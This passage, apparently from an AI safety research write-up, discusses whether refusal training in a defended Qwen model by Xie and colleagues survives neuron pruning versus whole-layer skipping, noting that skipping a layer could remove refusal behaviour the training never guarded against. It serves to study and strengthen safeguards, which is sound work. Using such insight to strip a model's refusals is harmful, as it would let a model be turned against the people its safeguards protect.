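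Skipping a layer removes all of its neurons at once, so forty neurons in that layer would all be lost, but only one of four neurons spread across four layers would be. Encouragingly, after repeated pruning of their defended Qwen model, Xie and colleagues found replacement neurons in several groups of layers. But their training silenced individual neurons and never a whole layer, so the model was never trained to refuse with a layer missing. Methods that make repairs during quantization or train layer routers for safety at least train against the kind of damage they are meant to withstand.
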